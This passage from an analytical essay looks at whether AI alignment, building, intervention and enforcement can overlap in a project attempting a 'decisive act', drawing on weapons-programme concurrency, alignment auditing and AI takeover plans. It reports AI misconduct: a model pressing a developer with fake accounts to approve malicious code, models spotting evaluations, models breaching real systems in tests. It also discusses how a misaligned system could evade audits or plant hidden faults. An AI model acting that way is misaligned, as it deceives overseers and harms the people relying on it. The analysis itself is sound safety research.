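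A 1987 law forbids a major weapons programme to go beyond "low-rate" production before it has finished its initial operational tests, which try out the weapon in realistic conditions. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 only in March 2024, twelve years later than first planned. But it had kept buying aircraft at the supposedly low rate, and GAO reported that year that Lockheed had delivered more than 990, so by then the decision could hardly stop anything. The conditions for approval had also loosened. In 2018 GAO warned that officials planned to leave some critical faults unfixed until after the decision, and the officials replied that it was reasonable to resolve some of them during production.

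Most faults could be repaired, though repairs were not always worth the money. The watchdog group POGO warned in *21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* that the Air Force might never bring its first 108 F-35s up to full capability.

The F-35 programme then repeated the mistake with an upgrade to the aircraft's computers. The Pentagon refused deliveries of new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and then began accepting them with reduced software, Defense One (2025) reports. In September 2025 officials expected the first combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade in 2026, three years late. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Michael Schmidt, who ran the programme, blamed the attempt to develop, test and operate the aircraft at the same time.

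### Where the gate stood

| Programme | What overlapped | Could people repair mistakes? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | Trial phases, and manufacturing with trials | Mostly, by throwing doses away | FDA authorisation, before any public use |
| Atlas and Titan | Development, production and building launch sites | Yes, by altering missiles and sites | Test flights, before missiles went on duty |
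| F-35 | Flight testing and production | Usually, at a high price | Full-rate approval, after about 990 deliveries |

Operation Warp Speed mostly took the risk of making vaccines early, rather than using them early. It stored doses until regulators had reviewed the trial results, just as the Manhattan Project tested the plutonium bomb at Trinity before using it. Even a complete failure would therefore have wasted only money and time. By contrast, pilots were already flying the F-35 while engineers looked for its faults, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in July 2015 with limited capabilities.

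Who decides whether a programme can proceed probably matters as well. The FDA, which did not make vaccines, decided whether to authorise them, and independent boards examined the trial data. The Pentagon both bought the F-35 and judged whether it was ready, and each new delay gave it another reason to keep production going. A company preparing a decisive act would be in the Pentagon's position unless someone outside it could refuse permission.

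But an outside judge would need something to measure. Phase 3 trials compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people while the disease is circulating, which comes close to a full test of whether the vaccine works. A decisive act allows no such test, so an AI project could have a judge as independent as the FDA who was still far less confident.

### Studies across many programmes

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so figures for many programmes would help. The Congressional Budget Office tried to supply them in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, which covered 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s, including the Patriot missile and the M1 tank. It measured overlap as the percentage of initial operational testing that managers planned to do after approving production, from 0 (all testing before approval) to 100 (all testing after).

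It compared these scores with how much the cost per weapon grew, excluding inflation and changes in the number ordered, and with how late the first unit was ready.

| Planned overlap | Programmes | Average final cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 288% | about 50% |
| Medium | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 193% | 59% |

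Programmes with more overlap tended to have more cost growth, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.38, so overlap accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth. With just 14 programmes, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so this one could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the worst case, the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its estimate, lowers the correlation only to 0.33.

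Overlap had almost no relationship with delay. The study reports a correlation of 0.12, but recalculating it from the study's own table gives minus 0.12. If anything, programmes with more overlap were delayed slightly less.

An earlier review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defence, reached a similar result in 1977. The board looked at 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and found no correlation between overlap and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. It did not publish detailed data or definitions, so the Congressional Budget Office could not check the finding.

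Neither result shows whether overlapping saves time, because both reviews measured programmes against their own plans. A programme that planned on six years and took nine slipped by 50%, but it still finished a year sooner than one that planned on ten and took ten. To find the saving, an analyst would need to estimate how long the same weapon would have taken without the overlap. The Pentagon never prepared that estimate, and the study suggested that Congress ask for it.

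Managers also choose when to overlap. Overlap would look worse than it is if they chose it because a programme was urgent or already late, and better than it is if they chose it when the technology seemed easy. Fourteen programmes are far too few to separate these effects.

The most serious problem is that the study left out cancelled weapons; all 14 that it covered reached the armed forces. The defence secretary cancelled the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun in 1985 after tests raised doubts about whether it worked. The Army had already bought 146 of them. The Cheyenne helicopter, another concurrent programme, was also cancelled.

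Such omissions could hide a large effect. Suppose the Pentagon cancels ten of 20 heavily overlapped programmes but only four of 20 step-by-step ones. If the surviving programmes all run equally late, a study of deployed weapons will find that overlap makes no difference, even though it raised the chance of cancellation from 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but the 1988 study does not rule them out. For a decisive act, the chance of complete failure matters far more than the average delay among the successes.

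Policy-makers seem to have relied on memorable cases instead. After the C-5 transport plane developed cracks in its wings and several other concurrent programmes went badly, the Pentagon turned in 1969 to testing prototypes before buying. By 1977 it was worried about how long programmes took, and the Defense Science Board recommended more concurrency. After DIVAD and the B-1B bomber, which had serious problems with its defensive electronics, a presidential commission recommended in 1986 that testing come first again.

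Public attention distorts the record in both directions. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed are famous because they succeeded, and the F-35's faults are unusually well documented because Congress has required GAO to review the programme every year. Few investigators study programmes that overlapped their steps and finished roughly on time, as Pershing I did, or programmes that officials abandoned before they had cost enough to cause a scandal.

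## Research evidence on how far alignment work can be done in parallel

A project planning a decisive act would most want to speed up alignment, because it can't act until that work is done. A government can get more vaccines or missiles by hiring engineers and building factories, but whether more researchers would speed up alignment depends on how much of the work is serial, with each part needing the result of the one before.

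### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a toy model in 2022 to illustrate the limits of parallel alignment research. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four blocks that each take 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these blocks at once, but the work would still take 25 years, however many others joined them.

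So a tenth of the work determines how long the project takes. Soares used the model to criticise researchers who justify advancing AI by saying it also helps alignment. If AGI is 26 years away, the alignment work finishes with a year to spare. If research brings AGI two years closer, the alignment work can't finish in time, even if that research also completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

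The numbers are invented, and Soares said his real view was more complicated. His examples of serial work were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He thought such advances usually need someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Some have to wait for a new generation, which learns the old concepts well enough to see what is wrong with them. Studying how an AI system behaves is much easier to divide, because many people can make observations at the same time.

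One reader objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, as the speed of wartime technology shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Groves could put thousands of people to work because physicists had already told him roughly what a bomb and a reactor were. If alignment still lacks ideas of that kind, a crash programme would mostly speed up the 900 years of parallel work, which were not the bottleneck.

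Another reader doubted that a project needs a complete theory. Rough methods might be good enough to align an AI about as capable as a human expert, which could then help align a stronger one. This would avoid the 25-year blocks, but only if alignment methods stayed ahead of the AI's abilities at every step.

### Whether researchers "stack"

Soares later added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Four times as many skilled people would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each researcher with strong ideas tends to start a new line of work. He thought good colleagues and support staff might double such a researcher's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pursue the same direction, and all had failed.

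If every line of work would succeed after exactly 30 years, starting more of them would save no time. In practice, some would succeed sooner than others, so extra lines would save some time, but each new one would save less than the last, as with other parallel routes.

Extra attempts may still raise the chance of at least one success. One reader suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that 1% of them would succeed. If the teams' chances were independent, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. But reviewers would have to recognise it, and if they wrongly approved 5% of the failures, the project would end up with about five false solutions for each real one.

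The same reader had a more hopeful explanation for the lack of stacking. From experience in academia, the reader guessed that only one in every 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would make each other more productive on a new problem. A field of ten researchers has only 45 pairs, so it would probably include no such match. A field of a hundred has 4,950 pairs and would include about 5 to 25 matches. If this guess is right, stacking should become more common as the field grows, provided that the right people find each other.

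Other suggestions are meant to shorten the serial blocks. A project could take routine tasks off its best thinkers, pay experts to answer their questions, or give them AI assistants trained for research. These measures make one person faster, which is what Soares's model requires.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Soares's model treats the length of the serial blocks as fixed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) instead treats the limit on parallel work as something technology can change. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

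Trammell argues that doubling a country's factories can double its output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". At any moment, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them.

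Suppose a company's tools let at most 1,000 AI researchers work usefully on alignment at once. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 would help a great deal, but increasing it further to 100,000 would achieve nothing until somebody improved the tools. Improving them is itself a research problem, with its own limit on how many researchers can usefully work on it at once.

Trammell applies this to the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster once they can do AI research. In most growth models, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. If the speed of progress has a ceiling, there are three cases.

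| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens after AI research becomes automatic |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the amount of research effort | Progress takes off as the usual models predict |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research effort | Progress still takes off, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

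Nobody yet knows which case is right. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the ceiling, which would explain why economists paid little attention to the ceiling.

For a project with a lead of a few months, these long-run cases matter less than how high the ceiling is when the lead begins. Trammell is fairly optimistic about that. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records immediately, so replacing human researchers with AI ones might raise the ceiling a lot in a single jump. But experiments would still take time, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but making each one finish sooner requires technical advances such as faster chips.

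Some economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The result concerns growth across a whole economy over years, so it is little reassurance for a project that has to finish its alignment work in nine months.

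Trammell suggests measuring the limit on parallel work directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and see how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, the extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much spending can raise that limit. Without a fixed time, it would be hard to separate the effect of adding agents from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

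The experiment would be well worth running, but it would probably overestimate how far alignment work can be done in parallel. Agents working on NanoGPT can tell at once which ideas worked, because training cost is easy to measure. A better version would ask groups of agents to find flaws that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

### Large gains where answers can be checked

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

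Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a century of continuous work by one agent. That is striking next to Soares's 25-year blocks, particularly since his examples of serial work came from mathematics and mathematical physics. But many of the agents may have followed dead ends or repeated one another, so the total doesn't mean that they compressed a century of necessary work into four days. Comparing this run with one of 100 or 1,000 agents would show how much the extra agents contributed.

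There is also a dispute about where the main idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have started with the kind of insight that Soares thought would take longest, and the case would mainly show that they are good at carrying out a plan. Even if OpenAI is right, mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, which nobody has done for alignment.

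Evidence about AI research itself comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

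The main public measurement is an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers.

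METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, so Anthropic may still be well below Trammell's ceiling. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### What a tenfold speed-up would do to the serial blocks

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the rate of AI progress takes far more than twice the labour. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

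Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

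Cotra stresses that this acceleration is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside, rather than as if each had nine more colleagues. Anthropic probably could not have matched it however many people it hired.

If Cotra is right, AI is shortening serial work, which Soares thought was very hard to do. A tenfold speed-up would reduce a 25-year block of serial work to two and a half years, which fits within the one to three years of Greenblatt's Plan B. It would not fit Plan C, since finishing in nine months would take about a 33-fold speed-up.

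How much extra labour speeds up the work depends largely on whether the work needs experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour speeds up progress only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, and the block still takes eight years. Pure theory would gain more, but only if AI speeds up the invention of new concepts as much as it speeds up programming, which METR's assessment doesn't show. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

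A general speed-up also shortens the time until a dangerous system exists, for the leader and for any rival with similar tools. An alignment team gains from it only if alignment speeds up at least as much as the rest of AI research. The evidence suggests that alignment speeds up less, because AI helps most where researchers can check its answers quickly.

### Why alignment is harder to check than a proof

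A proof checker accepts correct proofs and rejects wrong ones, so if 10,000 agents attempt a proof, only one needs to succeed. Alignment researchers have no comparable check, because they have to infer what a system would do in situations they can't safely create.

A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. The report supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests. Some of these arguments suggest only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

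This strategy gathers evidence in parallel, and it works best if the four arguments can fail separately. The report warns that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. That would make both the current tests and the experience with earlier models less reliable, since much of that experience presumably came from tests too.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their fairly light review relied on the internal version of the report and did not involve the access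 that METR later received.

The reason for their agreement would not apply to a decisive act. A company can reasonably deploy a model it doesn't fully trust if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A system able to stop every rival would be far too powerful for that argument, so the project would have to rely on the evidence of alignment that METR found inadequate.

Models are also getting better at noticing tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in the tests much weaker evidence of alignment, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

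During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Repeating the same tests a thousand times would not settle the disagreement. Researchers would need tests that the models can't recognise, or a way to examine the models' internal workings.

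Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is progressing well, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

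This decision makes sense if powerful AI is close, but it moves effort away from the deep understanding that Soares thought would take longest. Even the shorter horizon of 18 months is twice the longest lead in Plan C, so most of that work would have to be finished before the lead began.

### Checking in parallel with "bumpers"

If nobody can be sure of aligning a system on the first attempt, a project might try to catch and correct failures. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model as well as they could and audit it with many methods at the same time. Some auditors would look inside the model, while others would try to provoke bad behaviour. If the auditors found a warning sign, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again. They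 would also monitor the model for problems after release.

According to the essay, no single method is reliable enough, but about half a dozen "largely-independent" ones should together catch any dangerous misalignment in a system about as capable as a human expert. To avoid being caught, such a system would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many fake ones.

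The audits can run in parallel, but the rounds of repair must happen in sequence because each one starts from what the last one found. Six rounds of six weeks each, for example, would take more than eight months. More auditors might shorten each round a little, and better diagnosis might reduce the number of rounds. According to the essay, each repair could require discarding a large part of an expensive training run, and developers may need rivals and regulators to give them more time.

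Repeated rounds also make the tests less reliable, because each time developers change the training until the warning signs disappear, they may be selecting a model that evades the tests instead of one that is aligned. The essay suggests that an excellent set of tests might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, but that a handful of rounds could be too many if there are only two or three tests.

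Repeated audit failures suggest that a project's training method rarely works, which makes an eventual pass less trustworthy even if the audits remain as accurate with reuse. Suppose that audits pass every aligned model and catch 90% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the project needs about two attempts on average to get a pass, and the passing model has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in ten works, the project needs about five attempts, and the chance rises to 47%. A project that has just failed its fifth audit would be under great pressure to accept a pass on the sixth, though it should trust that pass less than one on the first attempt.

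Developers can test the whole set of bumpers by asking a "red team" to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If the red team succeeds, the bumpers need more work. If the red team fails, that is only weak reassurance, because it can build only a few of the many possible kinds of misaligned model.

The essay's argument covers only early AGI. According to the essay, the approach will probably start failing with systems that reason much better than people, which might find ways around the tests that no human would think of. Yudkowsky's case for a decisive act assumes a system with abilities that humans lack, so bumpers may not be enough for the system that carries out the act. Bumpers could help a project align human-level AI researchers, but those researchers would then have to work out how to align the stronger system, which adds another serial step.

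### Auditors with the same blind spot

A company short of time would probably use AI systems for much of the auditing. It could run thousands of copies cheaply, but they would tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes, about research, that the biases of one model's copies are highly correlated. On this view, Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. The problem is worse in auditing, where a blind spot could let a dangerous system through rather than only slow the work down, as it would in research. Adding copies would not remove the blind spot, just as running several routes in parallel does not remove a hidden fault they all share.

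In a partial example from 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

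The search seems to have missed the fourth case because it left out some transcripts, not because Claude misjudged what it read. A thousand more copies of Claude reading the same 141,000 transcripts would still have missed it. Staff found the case because an outside review gave them a reason to collect the records again.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search greatly reduced the risk of missing records, but Claude was still judging the behaviour of Claude models. If it tends to overlook some kinds of bad behaviour, it could miss them in all 9.2 million. The company's risk report also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such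 a review can catch errors that busy people miss, but it is weaker evidence than a review by somebody who doesn't share the model's training.

Companies could measure how much their auditors' blind spots overlap by planting known flaws in a set of models and recording which auditors miss which ones. If two auditors each miss 20% of the flaws and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about 4% in common. If they miss 15% in common, the second auditor catches few of the flaws the first missed. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so this would give only a rough guide, but a better one than assuming that different methods are independent.

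As with alignment teams, the most useful second opinion would probably come from outside the company. This would be awkward for a leading project, which would have to show outsiders its most secret system while rivals were only months behind, and then give the outsiders enough time to disagree.

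## Scenario studies of which steps could overlap

If a project cannot speed up alignment much, it has to save time by rearranging the other steps around it. Nobody has attempted a decisive act with AI, so there is no record of how well this works. The nearest thing to evidence is a handful of plans and scenarios detailed enough to specify the order of the steps.

### How published plans order the steps

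The plans that Greenblatt set out in October 2025 run from A to E, in order of how much political will they need.

| Plan | Who makes the time for safety work | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly unwilling | No real lead, only some computing power |
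| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In Plan C, the company uses the months it has to reach a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, when it entrusts its safety research and main decisions to AI systems.

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. It reuses the letters A to D for somewhat different plans. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises these plans along with estimates by Eli Lifland, another co-author. The plans differ in both the order of their steps and the time they allow.

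| Plan in *AI 2040* | Order of the main steps | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enforcement by agreement, then most of alignment | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | Sabotage of rivals, then alignment | 2–3 years | 50% |
| C | Alignment, then handoff | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | A race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |

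In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to slow AI development. During the first year, companies declare their large chip purchases, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while technicians fit data centres with devices that would detect it. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in public. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable and concentrate on alignment. Inspection therefore starts years before anyone has solved alignment, to make time for that work.

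Plan B is the scenario closest to a decisive act. The US government merges the major American laboratories' work into one project under the president, sabotages Chinese development, and spends the extra time on safety. The campaign starts before anyone has a system far beyond human ability. If it worked, it would count against Yudkowsky's claim that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. But by 2031 the president has to choose between handing off to AI systems and escalating towards war. The paper also warns that a real government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, taking on the risks of Plan B without gaining time for alignment.

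Lifland's individual percentages deserve little weight, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. Moving from Plan C to Plan B adds one or two years but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by only 10 percentage points. Plan A adds another 22 points, but it also makes research public and provides far more researchers and computing power, so the extra years don't explain the whole difference. Estimates for the same plan also differ by more than the estimates for different plans. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%, while two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at roughly 70%.

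These plans are not independent of one another either. Greenblatt and Larsen also wrote the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, which is the most detailed schedule for a company in a Plan C situation. If the two share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, all three documents probably contain it.

### The roadmap's schedule

The alignment roadmap has four phases and assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company first prepares, until AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research. It then keeps making its systems more capable while using them for safety work. Once the systems could take over AI research and safety work if they were trustworthy enough, the company stops increasing their general abilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Finally, it hands this work over to the systems, with a little of the lead left so that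 they can also proceed carefully.

The pause comes late because more capable systems get more safety work done in each month of it. In one of his rough estimates, Greenblatt raises the speed-up in AI research labour to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up in safety research. When AI multiplies general research labour by 3, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and at 15 it goes about 5 times as fast. On that estimate, using a month of lead at the later point produces more than two and a half times as much safety work. The drawback is that the company builds more dangerous systems before it has done most of the work on making them safe.

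There are exceptions. A company with a large lead can also pause earlier and still stay ahead. If its closest rival advances mostly by copying stolen models, slowing down early barely shrinks the lead, because the rival slows down too.

Meanwhile, the company uses AI labour to gain more time, for example by developing ways for countries to check one another's compliance with an agreement. So in this roadmap, preparation for enforcement overlaps with alignment. After the handoff, the AI systems decide whether to stop rivals by force. They might instead outpace rivals, give them the alignment methods, or arrange regulation or a deal.

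This order has the advantage that nobody relies on an AI system to stop rivals before deciding that it is trustworthy, but it leaves very little time for everything else. If a company with a nine-month lead spends seven months on the pause, it has two months to build what it needs, intervene and set up enforcement. AI systems may work very fast by then, but governments will still need time to negotiate, and inspectors will need time to travel and get access to buildings. According to the roadmap, Plan C provides too little time for real confidence, and a takeover by misaligned AI may be its most likely result.

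### An invented schedule

None of these plans gives a duration for each of the four steps, so the following figures are invented. Alignment takes 6 months, building 4, execution 1 and enforcement 6. Five months of enforcement can happen before the act, and one month has to follow it. In a second version, alignment takes 24 months and the other figures stay the same.

| What the project overlaps | Total if alignment takes 6 months | Total if alignment takes 24 months |
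|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 months | 35 months |
| Five months of enforcement work done early | 12 months | 30 months |
| Building also started at once | 8 months | 26 months |
| Alignment gate dropped as well | 6 months | 6 months |

The alignment gate is the decision that the system is trustworthy enough to act. Early enforcement work and early building together save nine months in both versions, which is more than half of the 17-month schedule but only about a quarter of the 35-month one. Once a project has made both changes, the date of the intervention depends on when the system passes the alignment gate.

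Without the gate, the project acts as soon as it finishes building, at the end of month 4, and the harder alignment turns out to be, the more time it saves by leaving that work unfinished. It saves two months in the short version by skipping the last third of its alignment work, and 20 months in the long version by skipping five-sixths of it.

Six months may well be too hopeful. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo in July 2026, report that he thinks alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, and that he does not expect anyone to solve it in time.

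### Preparing enforcement early

This is the safest overlap. The project assumes that the rules and equipment it prepares will still suit the situation after the act. If they don't, it wastes some money and has to redesign them, but it can usually finish the redesign before anyone gets hurt.

Much of the design work already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues want the draft ready in advance because leaders who suddenly decide to act will need something they can adopt quickly.

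The agreement would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models that already exist. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

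Governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking. The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, because these let developers do more with the same amount of computation.

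Enforcement has to reach everyone to be of much use. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A project that stopped only its closest rival would likewise be caught by the next one.

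Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Even one year would use up the longest lead the roadmap considers. Suppose enforcement in the invented schedule takes 18 months instead of 6, and one month of that work still has to wait until after the act. The other 17 months then become the critical path, and the total rises from 8 months to 18. To finish 8 months into its lead, the project would have to start preparing 10 months before the lead began.

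In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C, the president tries to negotiate a slowdown, but China insists on checking compliance for itself and the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The leading laboratory pauses anyway, then ends the pause when its competitors catch up. This is fiction, but it shows how a lead could be wasted without a method of inspection. The real timetable may be tighter than the fictional one, in which the countries make their deal in 2029. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI research had about an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028.

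Some of the work depends on other governments, though, so a project cannot finish it alone. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario explains in detail how national regulators would bind companies, but provides no procedure for countries to negotiate what those regulators should prohibit. A country that lets a rival cripple its economy in a dispute would want to know how the two would settle smaller disagreements, and inspection devices don't provide a way to do that.

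The invented schedule's assumption that five of the six months can come early is therefore optimistic. If the technical work takes two months and the other four have to wait for rivals to accept inspectors, the total is 11 months instead of 8. Rivals may be particularly unwilling to cooperate with a country that has just stopped their AI projects by force. Enforcement may also be planned but not yet working during those four months, when rivals have the strongest reason to resume their projects.

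Preparing openly has its own drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspection could leak sensitive information and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier. A government can easily shelve a draft treaty, but it may be reluctant to dismantle a surveillance system once it has one. Preparing in secret avoids some of these problems, but people who had no say may reject the result, as happened with the atomic energy bill the Interim Committee drafted in 1945.

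### Building before the system has passed its tests

Starting to build early saves four months in both versions of the invented schedule, but the project has to assume that the alignment work will not change what it needs to build. If a late test shows that the system is unsuitable and everything has to start again, the project will have wasted money and labour. The six-month version would still finish in 12 months, the same as if building had waited.

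This holds for things that people can design and check themselves, such as computing facilities, communications and an organisation with clear lines of authority. It is much less certain when the AI system does the designing.

First, the system may not be available early enough. According to the roadmap, AI may become very useful for many ways of gaining time only well after it has started to speed up AI research. If the system can't start designing until month 3, building ends in month 7 and the schedule takes nine months instead of eight. The system would also be doing this work while researchers were still finding out whether they could trust it.

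A misaligned system could put a hidden fault into what it designs. Even if the project's staff noticed, they would have to find every affected part before rebuilding. A three-month search would extend the schedule from 12 months to 15, so the project would finish later than if it had waited to start.

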